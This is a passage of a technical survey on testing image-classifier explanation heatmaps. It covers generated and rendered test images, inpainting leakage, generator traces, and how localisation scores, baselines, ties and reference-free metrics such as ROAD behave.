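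Rostane (2026), in *SpatialBench-UC*, used much simpler prompts, such as "A photo of a cat to the left of a chair", but a much older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Software based on an object detector then checked the arrangement of objects in the 800 pictures. In the January 2026 results, only 11.8% of the pictures passed, but the check was inconclusive for 76%, for instance because the software could not find one of the objects. Of the pictures with a conclusive result, 49.5% passed.

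### Drawing boxes for the generator

Layout-guided models take a prompt and a list of boxes, each labeled with a phrase such as "a dog". GLIGEN takes the boxes as an extra input, while BoxDiff adds them to an existing generator without further training. During generation, the generator computes attention maps that link each word to places in the picture, and BoxDiff steers the process so that the map for "dog" concentrates in the dog's box.

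The tester now has a position mask in advance, but it is only the requested box. The object might not fill the box or stay inside it.

On the same 200 prompts, Rostane found that BoxDiff raised the pass rate to 40.4%, and GLIGEN, running on Stable Diffusion 1.4, reached 51.6%. Of the pictures that got a verdict, 95.0% were correct for BoxDiff and 99.3% for GLIGEN. Boxes therefore nearly solve left-right placement, at least when both objects appear clearly enough for the detector to find them.

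Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure than whether an object is on the correct side. It is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An object the same size as its box but shifted sideways by a third of the box's width has an IoU of 0.5.

*Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan, April 2026) compares six layout-guided models using 319,086 pictures. A detector finds the most confident match for each phrase, and the software checks that match's IoU with the requested box against thresholds from 0 to 1. The layout score is the area under the resulting curve, which for a single object is close to the IoU. Because the software keeps only the most confident match, it would not register a second dog elsewhere in the picture. Anyone using the picture for a heatmap test would need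 to check for one.

*7Bench* (August 2025) reported layout scores of about 0.05 to 0.5, depending on the model and the kind of scene. If those scores behave like IoU, even the best correspond to errors as large as a third of a box's width. The models did worst with small boxes, and their scores fell as prompts named more objects.

The evidence on overlapping boxes is mixed. The models in *7Bench* seemed to handle them well, but *OverLayBench* (September 2025), which was built around dense overlaps, found that harder layouts consistently lowered the average IoU. A tester who wants overlapping animals should measure the effect of overlap on their own pictures.

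The input boxes can also leave visible outlines in the generated picture, and the scoring rules in *Canvas-to-Image* (November 2025) deduct points for this. In a heatmap test, such an outline would add an artificial edge at the border where the tester is measuring.

### How precise the placement has to be

Suppose a test measures the share of importance inside an object's outline, and the object is 60 pixels wide. A heatmap that covers the object evenly and nothing else should score 1. If the recorded mask is 20 pixels too far to the left, a third of the object lies outside it, and the same heatmap scores 0.67. The tester would blame the explanation method for an error in the mask's recorded position.

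A disconnected test doesn't have this problem. If the lower animal ends up 20 pixels too high, every bright pixel in the dead zone is still an error. If the animal lands entirely outside the dead zone, however, the zone may contain little for the filters to respond to, and a faulty method may leave it dark. Poor placement can therefore make a disconnected test too easy to pass, but it can't make a correct heatmap fail.

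### Accepting and rejecting pictures

Since no prompt or box places objects reliably, the tester should treat generated pictures as candidates:

1. Decide in advance what is acceptable, such as exactly two tabby cats with at least 80% of the lower one in the dead zone.
2. Generate several candidates for each class from different random noise. Rostane made four pictures per prompt, and Parolari and colleagues made eight.
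3. Find the objects with a detector, which gives boxes, or a segmenter, which gives outlines. It should be independent of the classifier and of the explanation methods in the test.
4. Look at each remaining picture to confirm the class and the number of objects, and to spot visible defects.
5. Reject the failures, and record the reasons and the rejection rate for each class.

Rostane's software is a good model for the third step because it can leave a picture unjudged. It does this when an object is missing, when two detections of the same kind have similar confidence, when side-by-side boxes overlap too much, or when their centres are less than a tenth of the picture apart in the relevant direction. Rostane chose that margin using 200 pictures labelled by a person. The rule about similar detections would reject nearly every good picture in a set like STACK-GEN, so when a class is repeated,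 the software should instead require two detections and check the position of each.

Someone still has to check the images by eye, because a detector whose only label for dogs is "dog" cannot confirm that one is a Bernese mountain dog. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, show how to organise this check. They used an image model to remove objects from photographs, and two people judged whether each removal had worked. If either said no, the researchers looked at the picture themselves and discarded it if the removal had clearly failed.

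To get 100 pictures that pass, a tester needs about 850 candidates at a pass rate of 11.8%, or about 190 at 51.6%. Generating that many is practical. Parolari and colleagues report that BoxDiff took 7.81 days on one graphics processor to make eight pictures for each of 3,319 prompts, or about 25 seconds per picture.

Rejecting failed pictures also changes what the test measures. If a generator succeeds with 90% of tabby cats and 10% of lizards, and the tester keeps everything that passes, the finished set will be mostly cats. Within each class, the remaining pictures will be those in which a detector finds the objects easily. Recording the success rate for each class reveals the imbalance between classes, and keeping a fixed number of pictures per class corrects it.

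### Inpainting inside a mask

Inpainting starts from a finished picture and a mask, and the generator fills in the masked area to match its surroundings. The software can then copy the original pixels back everywhere else:

$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot g$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $g$ is the generator's output, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the change should go and 0 elsewhere. This is the CutMix operation with a generated patch in place of the second photograph. The mask marks the exact area that may have changed, but not the outline of the object inside it.

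*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, July 2026) uses this technique to make test images for explanation methods. Its procedure, LLIFT, starts with a healthy brain scan and adds a lesion inside a chosen box. The original and altered scans are identical outside the box, so any difference between the classifier's logits for them must come from inside it. However, a heatmap explains the logit for one scan, and that logit can also depend on healthy tissue, so a bright pixel outside the box is not necessarily an error.

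The first of their two versions is a GAN (generative adversarial network), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator fills in the box, and the discriminator tries to distinguish the result from scans that already have lesions. The discriminator learns only from labels for whole scans, so nobody has to mark the lesions. In early attempts, a discriminator given the whole scan mostly missed small lesions, and one given only the box could not use the surrounding anatomy. The final discriminator receives each scan both complete and with the box blanked out.

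The second version adapts Stable Diffusion, using an add-on called ControlNet to feed it the scan with the box blanked out. For training, Wilming and colleagues swapped boxes containing known lesions between scans, so that the model would learn what lesions look like and not where they usually occur.

To compare the results, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the features a standard network computes from them.

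| | GAN version | Diffusion version |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the rest of the scan unchanged | The generator can only write inside the box | Software copies the original pixels back |
| FID between lesion scans and healthy scans | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| FID between lesion scans and generated scans | 41.69 | 7.61 |
| Typical failures | Artefacts in the box, with a faint lesion | Missing tissue, or structures unlike lesions |

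The columns cannot be compared, because even the distance between lesion scans and healthy scans differs sevenfold across them. Within each column, the generated scans are no closer to the lesion scans than untouched healthy scans are, apart from a trivial difference for the GAN. Wilming and colleagues point out that most of each scan is unchanged healthy tissue, which dominates the FID. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves visual inspection as the only evidence that the lesions look right.

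The lesions they imitate are also artificial. Wilming and colleagues trained both versions on an earlier dataset made by inserting patches of smoothed noise into healthy scans. The method could learn from real lesions too, but this experiment does not show how well.

Neither version is clearly better. The GAN needs less annotation and cannot change the image outside the box, but GANs were often unstable in training and sensitive to small design choices. The diffusion version benefits from a generator already trained on many images, but it depends on the copying step. Without that step, its FID against healthy scans rose from 4.78 to 8.20.

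### Edits that leak outside the mask

Many popular image editors produce a whole new picture from an existing one and an instruction. In their May 2026 study, Wen and colleagues covered an object with a transparent red mask and told Google's Nano Banana 2 to remove only that object. When it removed a television, the pink glow of an LED light on the wall behind also disappeared. *GALA*, an October 2026 study of placing objects in 3D scenes, reports that adding an object with a method that used Nano Banana could also alter the existing scene, and that errors accumulated as other software located the object and worked out its position.

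The share of an edit that falls outside the requested region varies widely. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared edited photographs with the originals in July 2026. In the median picture edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. The median was 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. This isn't a clean comparison of the tools, because GPT Image 2 was adding objects from a reference picture while the other two were filling in masks. Saving the pictures in a lossy format may also have changed some pixels.

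Wen and colleagues measured leakage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, computed only over pixels outside a slightly enlarged mask:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{out}} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{out}}}$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{out}}$ is the average squared change in those pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a higher ratio means less leakage. The average doesn't show how the change is spread across the pixels. A change of 2 levels in every pixel gives an MSE of 4 and a ratio of 42 decibels, and so does a change of 20 levels in 1% of the pixels. The first change is invisible, but the second could be a new object, so a tester should also look at a map of the differences.

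Wen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a scene change more when large objects are removed, so leakage that grew with object size could have misled them. However, $\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{out}}$ correlated only weakly with mask size (−0.17). Their main findings also held when they repeated the test with MAT, an older GAN-based inpainter that works very differently. MAT sometimes leaves visible marks, so neither set of pictures is perfect, but two such different inpainters are unlikely to produce the same false result.

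Copying back the original pixels stops leakage completely, but it can make the scene inconsistent, for example by removing a television but leaving its light on the wall. For a test that compares logits before and after an edit, an exact mask is usually worth this inconsistency. In a disconnected test, leakage into the dead zone doesn't matter, and leakage elsewhere changes the logit but not where the heatmap should be dark.

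### Traces of the generator

Generated pixels can carry faint statistical patterns that people don't notice but a network can learn. Kuturin and colleagues study detectors trained to tell generated photographs from real ones. They wanted to check heatmaps by replacing regions of a picture, but rejected diffusion inpainting because it would add the same patterns that the detector looks for.

A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs has little reason to learn the traces a generator leaves. The risk is greater when the tester trains a classifier on generated pictures and only one class has been through the generator. LLIFT's pairs have this flaw, since only the scans with lesions contain generated pixels. A classifier trained on them might learn to recognise generated texture instead of lesions. As long as the software restores the original pixels outside the box, the trace stays inside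 it, so a heatmap that highlights the box is still correct. If the whole scan were generated, the trace could be anywhere, and the box would no longer be the right answer. As a precaution, the tester can also inpaint healthy tissue into the healthy scans, so that both classes carry the trace.

File formats can reveal the class just as easily. Kuturin and colleagues' real photographs were WebP files and their generated ones were JPEGs. Their best detector scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated test pictures to WebP. A detector retrained on the converted pictures failed on generated pictures in their original JPEG format. It gave them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated, apparently because it had learned to recognise the conversion.

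Resizing and compressing both classes in the same way as a last step helped, but simple pixel statistics still separated them with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for chance. A tester should therefore process every class the same way from start to finish, because a shared file format may not remove every difference.

### When heatmaps steer the generator

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *IMAGINE*, found a clever way to control position that is unsuitable for testing heatmaps. Their method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a classifier recognises the desired class and its internal activations resemble those for a reference photograph. To move the object, they add a penalty:

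$$\lVert \mathbf{m}(f(\hat{x}), y) - \mathbf{a} \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the heatmap for class $y$ on the new picture $\hat{x}$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a blurred spot that the user places where the object should go. Wang, Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the heatmap and moved a jellyfish and a hummingbird to different parts of the picture.

If a tester used these pictures to evaluate Grad-CAM on the same classifier, Grad-CAM would highlight the chosen spot because the pictures were optimised to make it do so. It would score well even if it were wrong about what the classifier used. Testing a different explanation method or classifier reduces this circularity but may not remove it, since related methods tend to share errors.

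Selecting pictures can cause the same problem. If the tester generates 20 candidates and keeps those where Grad-CAM highlights the object, Grad-CAM's output helps determine which pictures it is tested on. BoxDiff is less worrying because it steers the generator's attention maps, not the classifier's.

### Rendered scenes with exact masks: CLEVR-XAI

3D rendering gives the tester the most control. The tester describes the shapes, materials, lights and camera, and software computes the picture from them. The software determines which object is visible at each pixel, so it can produce an exact mask, even where one object hides part of another.

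For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 pictures, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. The objects vary in shape, size, colour and material. To make the masks, they rendered every scene again with the lights off and each object in a different flat colour.

The network in this test answers questions about the pictures, choosing from 28 possible answers. Which objects matter depends on the question. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask contains just that sphere. The test has 39,761 simple questions like this one. Two questions about the same picture can call for different heatmaps, so a method can't easily succeed by highlighting whatever stands out. Objects often touch or overlap, so the network gets less help from the empty space around them.

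Another 100,000 questions are more complex, and for these an exact outline of each object doesn't settle what a heatmap should highlight. To answer "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", for example, the network has to find the cube and count other objects. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question. Here the narrowest would contain only the cube, the next would add the objects to its left, and a broader one would include everything considered at any step in working out the answer, such as other grey objects. The network may not follow any of these steps, so a low score on one mask is weak evidence against a heatmap.

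They compared ten explanation methods on a network trained on the original CLEVR pictures. The same software rendered the test pictures, so they resemble the training data and have no seams or blanked-out patches. Some results contradicted earlier comparisons of explanation methods.

Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods and ten ways of merging the values for red, green and blue, and reported the highest-scoring combination for each method, so methods with more options had more chances to do well. They also left out pictures on which Grad-CAM's heatmap was empty, which may have made Grad-CAM look better than it was.

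### FunnyBirds and removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, used rendering for a different purpose, to measure how much each part of an object matters to the classifier. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible combinations. The lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly, which shows that the task is learnable.

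The software can render the same bird without its beak, and the drop in the logit shows how much the beak mattered to this classifier. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training set, which avoids the usual objection that pictures with something removed look like nothing in the training data. For these birds, they counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a correct label.

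If removing the beak lowers the logit by 5, removing the tail by 3 and removing the wings by 1, a good heatmap should give the most importance to the beak and the least to the wings. This standard depends on what the trained network does, whereas a mask made in advance shows only what the network was supposed to use.

Removing one part at a time can still mislead when parts can replace one another. If the beak and the tail each identify the species, removing either one barely affects the prediction, so both seem unimportant even though removing both would change it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if the network processed them separately. They supplement it with tests that remove several parts at once, such as all those the heatmap marks as unimportant, to see whether the prediction stays the same.

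One study evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods on three qualities: whether the explanation includes the parts that matter, whether it ranks them correctly, and whether it changes with the class. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, had the highest average score, 0.90. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients had the highest average. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their heatmaps are coarse and the parts are small.

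Every method was weak at ranking parts by importance. Most could find the important parts but could not reliably identify which mattered more. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another, and explanations for VGG16 scored consistently higher than those for ResNet-50, so results on one network do not reliably carry over to another.

The birds look like cartoons, and Hesse and colleagues accept that they don't represent all the difficulties of natural photographs. They also tried textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, and found that this hardly changed their results because the networks learned to ignore the additions. In SMERF, however, Kim and colleagues found that stadium backgrounds lowered the scores sharply. The scoring may explain part of the difference. SMERF lowers a heatmap's score for marking the background as important, while the ranking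 test in FunnyBirds compares only the parts of the bird with one another.

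## Scoring the heatmaps

Once the tester has the pictures and knows which regions the classifier can use, they have to turn each heatmap into a number. Several formulas do this, and they sometimes rank the same two heatmaps differently. Smaller choices, such as how to treat negative values, can also change the result.

### Four scores on a heatmap of 16 cells

Suppose a heatmap has only 16 cells, and the object the classifier uses fills the four at the top left, shown in bold. Here are two possible heatmaps, one with a sharp peak and one more even:

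$$\text{peaked}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{9}&\mathbf{1}&2&2\\ \mathbf{0}&\mathbf{0}&2&1\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{even}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{3}&2&2\\ \mathbf{3}&\mathbf{3}&2&2\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The four main scores work as follows on the peaked map:

- **Share of attribution** is the sum of the positive values in the region divided by the sum over the whole map, or 10/20 = 0.5. *Score-CAM* (2019) used it with boxes around objects, and the Grid Pointing Game uses it with grid cells.
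- **L2 share** squares every value first and takes the square root at the end, as in the dead-zone test. The squares add up to 82 in the region and 98 overall, so the score is $\sqrt{82/98}$, or 0.91.
- **Top-k overlap** takes the $k$ highest cells, where $k$ is the size of the region, and gives the fraction that lie inside it. The four highest values are 9, 2, 2 and 2, and only the 9 is inside, so the score is 0.25. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) calls this Relevance Rank Accuracy.
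- **Intersection over union** treats the four highest cells as a shape and compares it with the region. They have one cell in common and cover seven in all, so the score is 1/7, or 0.14.

| Score | Peaked map | Even map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| L2 share | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Top-k overlap | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The peaked map scores better on the L2 share, and the even map scores better on the other three. Squaring turns the 9 into 81, which is 83% of the total, so that one cell largely determines the L2 score.

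The share of attribution and top-k overlap can also disagree, because top-k overlap ignores how large the values are. If the even map had a 2 in each of the 12 cells outside the object, its top-k overlap would still be 1, but its share would fall to 12/36, or 0.33, below the peaked map's 0.5.

Intersection over union adds nothing to top-k overlap when both use as many cells as the region has. An overlap of $r$ then gives an intersection over union of $r/(2-r)$, so the two always rank heatmaps in the same order. *READ* (2026), a study of explanations for video, instead uses the highest 25% of values, which makes the best possible score depend on the object's size. For an object that covers 5% of the picture, a heatmap can't score above 0.2. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) matches the number of selected points to the size of the true region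 to avoid this kind of problem.

Real heatmaps also produce such disagreements. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Playing the network backward*, scored explanations of a vision transformer on 565 photographs with outlined objects. KernelSHAP, one of the methods, divides a picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hides random combinations of them, and estimates the importance of each. It scored 0.961 on the pointing game, against 0.873 for a version of LRP. But that version of LRP scored higher on the share of attribution, with 0.644 against 0.565 for KernelSHAP.

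The L2 share gives extra weight to bright cells. This suits a dead zone, where a low score is good, because one bright false spot is more likely to mislead a reader than a faint haze. When the score is meant to reward finding an object, though, one bright cell on the object can produce a high score even if a lot of the importance is misplaced.

### What an uninformative heatmap scores

The uniform baseline depends on the formula as well as the region. Suppose every pixel in a picture of 224 by 224 has the value $c$, and the dead zone covers 54 rows. The share of attribution in the dead zone is

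$$\frac{54\times 224\times c}{224\times 224\times c}=\frac{54}{224}=0.241$$

and the L2 share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{54\times 224\times c^2}{224\times 224\times c^2}}=\sqrt{0.241}=0.491$$

The right comparison for Grad-CAM's L2 share of 0.227 on STACK-MIX is 0.491. Comparing it with 0.241 would make Grad-CAM look barely better than a uniform map.

The region's size also determines the chance levels for the other scores. A random map has an expected top-k overlap of 0.241 with this dead zone. For intersection over union, *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023) compares two maps of random values between 0 and 1, keeps the values above a threshold $t$ in each, and gets a chance level of $(1-t)/(1+t)$. Setting $t$ to 0.759, so each map keeps 24.1% of its pixels, gives 0.137. In the 16-cell example, the chance levels are 0.25 and 0.14, the same as the peaked map's scores.

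In the dead-zone test, Eigen-CAM averages 51.7 hundredths on STACK-MIX and 55.8 on STACK-GEN, both worse than the uniform map's 49.1. With 100 pictures, these averages are uncertain by about 2.0 and 2.2, respectively. The gap of 2.6 on STACK-MIX could therefore be chance, but the gap of 6.7 on STACK-GEN is too large for that.

Squaring a heatmap's L2 share gives the dead zone's share of its squared brightness. Over a set of heatmaps, the average of these squares is the square of the mean L2 share plus the square of its standard deviation. For Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX, that is $0.227^2+0.134^2$, so on average about 7% of the squared brightness lies in the dead zone, compared with 24% for a uniform map and 31% for Eigen-CAM.

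Beating the uniform baseline doesn't show that a method takes the network's connections into account, because a heatmap that ignores both the picture and the network can beat it too. For example, a fixed round spot in the middle of the picture, fading outwards along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 56 pixels, has an L2 share of about 0.26 in the dead zone. A spot half as wide would score about 0.04. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured worse averages than 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM on both sets, and Grad-CAM was only slightly better.

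Large objects make it easier to get a high score on measures where higher is better. *Score-CAM* reports that, on 500 ImageNet photographs, more than 60% of its heatmaps' brightness fell inside the object's box, and notes that objects in this collection often fill most of the picture. If the boxes covered half of each picture on average, a uniform heatmap would score 50%. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time series, includes versions of two ranking scores that correct for the size of the true region.

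### Small gaps between methods

Grad-CAM's average on STACK-MIX was only 1.7 points higher than Ablation-CAM's. If the researchers scored all 100 pictures, the standard errors of the two averages are about 1.3 and 1.0 (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pictures).

Whether that gap is real depends on how the two methods' scores vary together. If they varied independently from picture to picture, the gap would have a standard error of 1.7, as large as the gap itself. If both methods tended to do badly on the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be only 0.6, and the gap would probably be real. A table of averages and standard deviations doesn't include this correlation, so the tester has to subtract one method's score from the other's on each picture and look at the spread of the differences.

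The correlation between methods varies a lot. On mosaics of cats and cars, Fresz and colleagues found that most pairs of methods had correlations near zero, and the highest was 0.54. On mosaics of two similar dog breeds, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost perfectly correlated.

To compare the methods, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their test pictures, with replacement, and used the same samples for every method. For the pointing game, which has only hits and misses, they used McNemar's test, which uses the pictures where one method hit and the other missed. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because with enough methods some gaps will look significant by chance.

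### Negative values

Some methods give negative importance to pixels that count against the class. The share of attribution usually ignores them. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* instead sorts all the importance in a mosaic into four groups, borrowing the terms for right and wrong answers in classification:

| | On photographs of the target class | On other photographs |
|---|---|---|
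| Positive importance | True positive | False positive |
| Negative importance | False negative | True negative |

Suppose a heatmap has 60 units of positive and 20 of negative importance on the target photographs, and 40 positive and 80 negative on the others. Precision, which is the Focus score, is the share of positive importance that is on the target photographs, 60/100 or 0.6. Sensitivity is the share of importance on the target photographs that is positive, 60/80 or 0.75. Specificity is the share of importance on the other photographs that is negative, 80/120 or 0.67.

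Some testers, including Zimmermann and colleagues, take absolute values before scoring. The target photographs would then have 80 units out of 200, a share of 0.4. These photographs fill half the mosaic, so chance is 0.5, and a heatmap that scored above chance with positive values would now score below it. Absolute values are a poor choice for mosaics because they count negative importance on the wrong photographs as an error when it may be correct.

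No method that Fresz and colleagues tested did well on every score. B-cos networks had high precision but a specificity near zero, because they produced hardly any negative values. With ResNet-50 on mosaics from all of ImageNet, even the best method's average specificity was below 0.6. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP (the family that KernelSHAP belongs to) for these mosaics, with reservations about both.

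They also found that sensitivity ranked the methods more consistently than precision did, and they consider this an advantage. On the dog mosaics, agreement between the rankings from different mosaics was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision, where 1 means identical rankings. But this consistency may reflect how many negative values each method produces. A method whose importance is 90% positive, spread evenly over the whole mosaic, has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. Sensitivity can therefore rank methods consistently even when none of them locates the right breed.

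Rescaling can also create false importance. Dividing a heatmap by its largest absolute value leaves all these scores unchanged, but shifting it so that its lowest value becomes 0 can change them. If a heatmap runs from −1 to 1, shifting and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 turns every 0 into 0.5, so a dead zone that was correctly blank now appears important.

### Enlargement and blank heatmaps

A dead zone of 54 pixel rows covers 3.4 rows of a 14 by 14 heatmap. Scoring the heatmap at that size would mean rounding the dead zone to three rows, where a uniform heatmap has an L2 share of 0.463, or to four, where the share is 0.535. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this choice by enlarging the heatmap before scoring it.

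The L2 share depends on how the software enlarges the map. The software can turn each cell into a solid block of 16 by 16 pixels or blend smoothly between neighbouring cells. For one bright cell surrounded by zeros, both methods give the same total brightness, but blending reduces the L2 norm by a third because it flattens the peak. For a broad patch of equal values, the norm hardly changes. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the heatmaps were enlarged the same way.

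Localisation scores can also improve just because the original map has smaller cells. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) computed importance on grids of 4 by 4, 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 cells. Localisation scores improved with finer grids, but the trends stayed much the same in a deletion test, which removes the most important parts and records how the classifier's output changes.

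The rule for scoring blank heatmaps has to depend on whether high or low scores are better. Zimmermann and colleagues add a tiny number to the denominator, so a blank map scores 0, as it does under the rule that Rao and colleagues use. This is the worst possible score in both studies, where higher is better, but the same method would give a blank map a perfect score in a dead-zone test, where lower is better. It is safest to count blank maps separately and report the average both with and without them.

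### Ties and the advantage of superpixels

The pointing game assumes that a heatmap has one highest point. Heatmaps that only mark pixels as important or unimportant have no such point, and *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) gives this as a reason not to use the game for them. Superpixel methods have a similar problem, because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value.

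Zimmermann and colleagues scored their heatmaps with Quantus, a software package that counts a hit if any of the highest-valued pixels lies on the object. KernelSHAP's highest region had a median size of 1,031 pixels, and only one of them had to lie on the object for a hit. They repeated the test in two ways, first by calculating the chance that a pixel drawn at random from the highest ones would be a hit, and then by averaging every heatmap over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels before finding the highest point. The table shows some of the results for the vision transformer.

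| Method | Any highest pixel counts | One random highest pixel | After averaging over blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| LRP | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

Most of the superpixel methods' advantage therefore came from the tie rule. The same happened on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, where the best superpixel scores fell from 0.972 and 0.965 to about 0.83, slightly below the best of the other methods. Averaging over blocks helped methods that work pixel by pixel, probably because it removes isolated bright pixels. These were ordinary photographs, so a hit shows only that a heatmap agrees with the object's outline. But the tie rule would give superpixels the same advantage on composites or generated scenes.

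Ties also affect top-k overlap. Zimmermann and colleagues used the 1,000 highest-valued pixels. In more than half of KernelSHAP's heatmaps, all 1,000 came from a larger region of equal values, so which pixels counted depended on how the sorting software ordered ties.

### Testing the scores that need no known positions

For most photographs, nobody knows the right heatmap, so testers have to rely on measures such as Average Drop. In a May 2026 study, Domeniconi and colleagues used pictures with known answers to find out which of these measures to trust.

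They drew six kinds of geometric shape (filled or empty circles, squares and triangles) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied at random in colour, rotation, size and position, and some were very small. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The test backgrounds did not appear in training. They trained ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and all four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

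This is good evidence that the networks relied on the shapes, but not that they relied on every pixel. A few corners might be enough to recognise a square. A network might tell an empty circle from a filled one by using the background inside the circle, which a mask of the circle's own pixels would leave out.

Domeniconi and colleagues made heatmaps with ten methods. Five came from the CAM family (Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM, Score-CAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM), and the others were LIME, DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. They applied the CAM methods to an early layer, where the maps are fine enough for small shapes but also noisier than usual. They then compared each heatmap $L$ with the known region $G$ using cosine similarity:

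$$\mathrm{sim}(L,G)=\frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two maps' pixel-by-pixel products. A heatmap that marks the whole shape evenly and nothing else scores 1. A uniform heatmap scores the square root of the shape's share of the picture, which is 0.1 for a shape that covers 1%.

The last step was to check how closely six measures that need no known positions followed this similarity:

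- Average Drop is the relative loss of confidence after multiplying the picture by the heatmap, which dims it.
- Complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap, so lower is better.
- Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new one made from the dimmed picture.
- ADCC, from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), combines those three with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is bad.
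- ROAD replaces 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels with noisy blends of their surroundings, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. The score is the average difference in confidence between the two orders.
- ARCC, the study's own proposal, is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop.

ARCC followed the known regions most closely and Average Drop least closely. Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using the average of its three scores. Average Drop came last again, while ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

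The evidence against Average Drop is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring ARCC to ROAD. ARCC did better than ROAD only on the shapes, where the scores were compared with cosine similarity. ARCC and cosine similarity both depend on each pixel's brightness, whereas ROAD uses only the ranking of pixels by brightness. In one example, Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the map bright. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Sensitivity to brightness is useful, but it gave ARCC an advantage in the comparison on shapes.

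They also tried three trivial heatmaps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs: random values, 1 everywhere except for a single 0, and the map of 0.5s that fools Average Drop. The map of ones gets a nearly perfect Average Drop because multiplying by 1 leaves the picture unchanged. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes a similar map, called Fake-CAM, that also gets a nearly perfect coherency score.

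Complexity catches the map of ones but not the map of halves. Suppose the classifier loses 10% of its confidence when the whole picture is half as bright. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the new heatmap is the same as the old one. ADCC is then

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{1-0.5}+\frac{1}{1-0.1}}=0.73$$

which is a respectable score for a heatmap with no information. ROAD is close to zero for this map, since almost all the pixels tie and removing them in either order has much the same effect. If ROAD were 0.02, ARCC would be 0.06. In the experiment, both ROAD and ARCC gave all three trivial maps low scores.

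ROAD should also be better than Average Drop at detecting false highlights in a dead zone. Average Drop doesn't penalize a heatmap for keeping pixels that don't matter. ROAD removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so if a heatmap ranks such pixels highly, the model's confidence falls too slowly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues stopped reporting Average Drop, citing another critique of it, and use measures that remove or restore pixels step by step.

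Scores based on known positions have the opposite weakness. As Fresz and colleagues point out, a heatmap with a single bright pixel on the right photograph would get a perfect score.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a localisation score:

- the classifier, the layer the method explains, and the evidence that the classifier can or can't use each region
- the formula, the exact region, and whether a high or a low score is good
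- the score of a uniform heatmap under the same formula, and preferably that of a fixed spot in the centre
- the treatment of negative values, any rescaling, and the method of enlargement
- the number of blank heatmaps, how they count, and the rule for ties
- the number of pictures, the spread of the scores, and the uncertainty of the paired differences between methods
- the number of settings the tester tried for each method, and whether the pictures used to choose among them were separate from the test pictures

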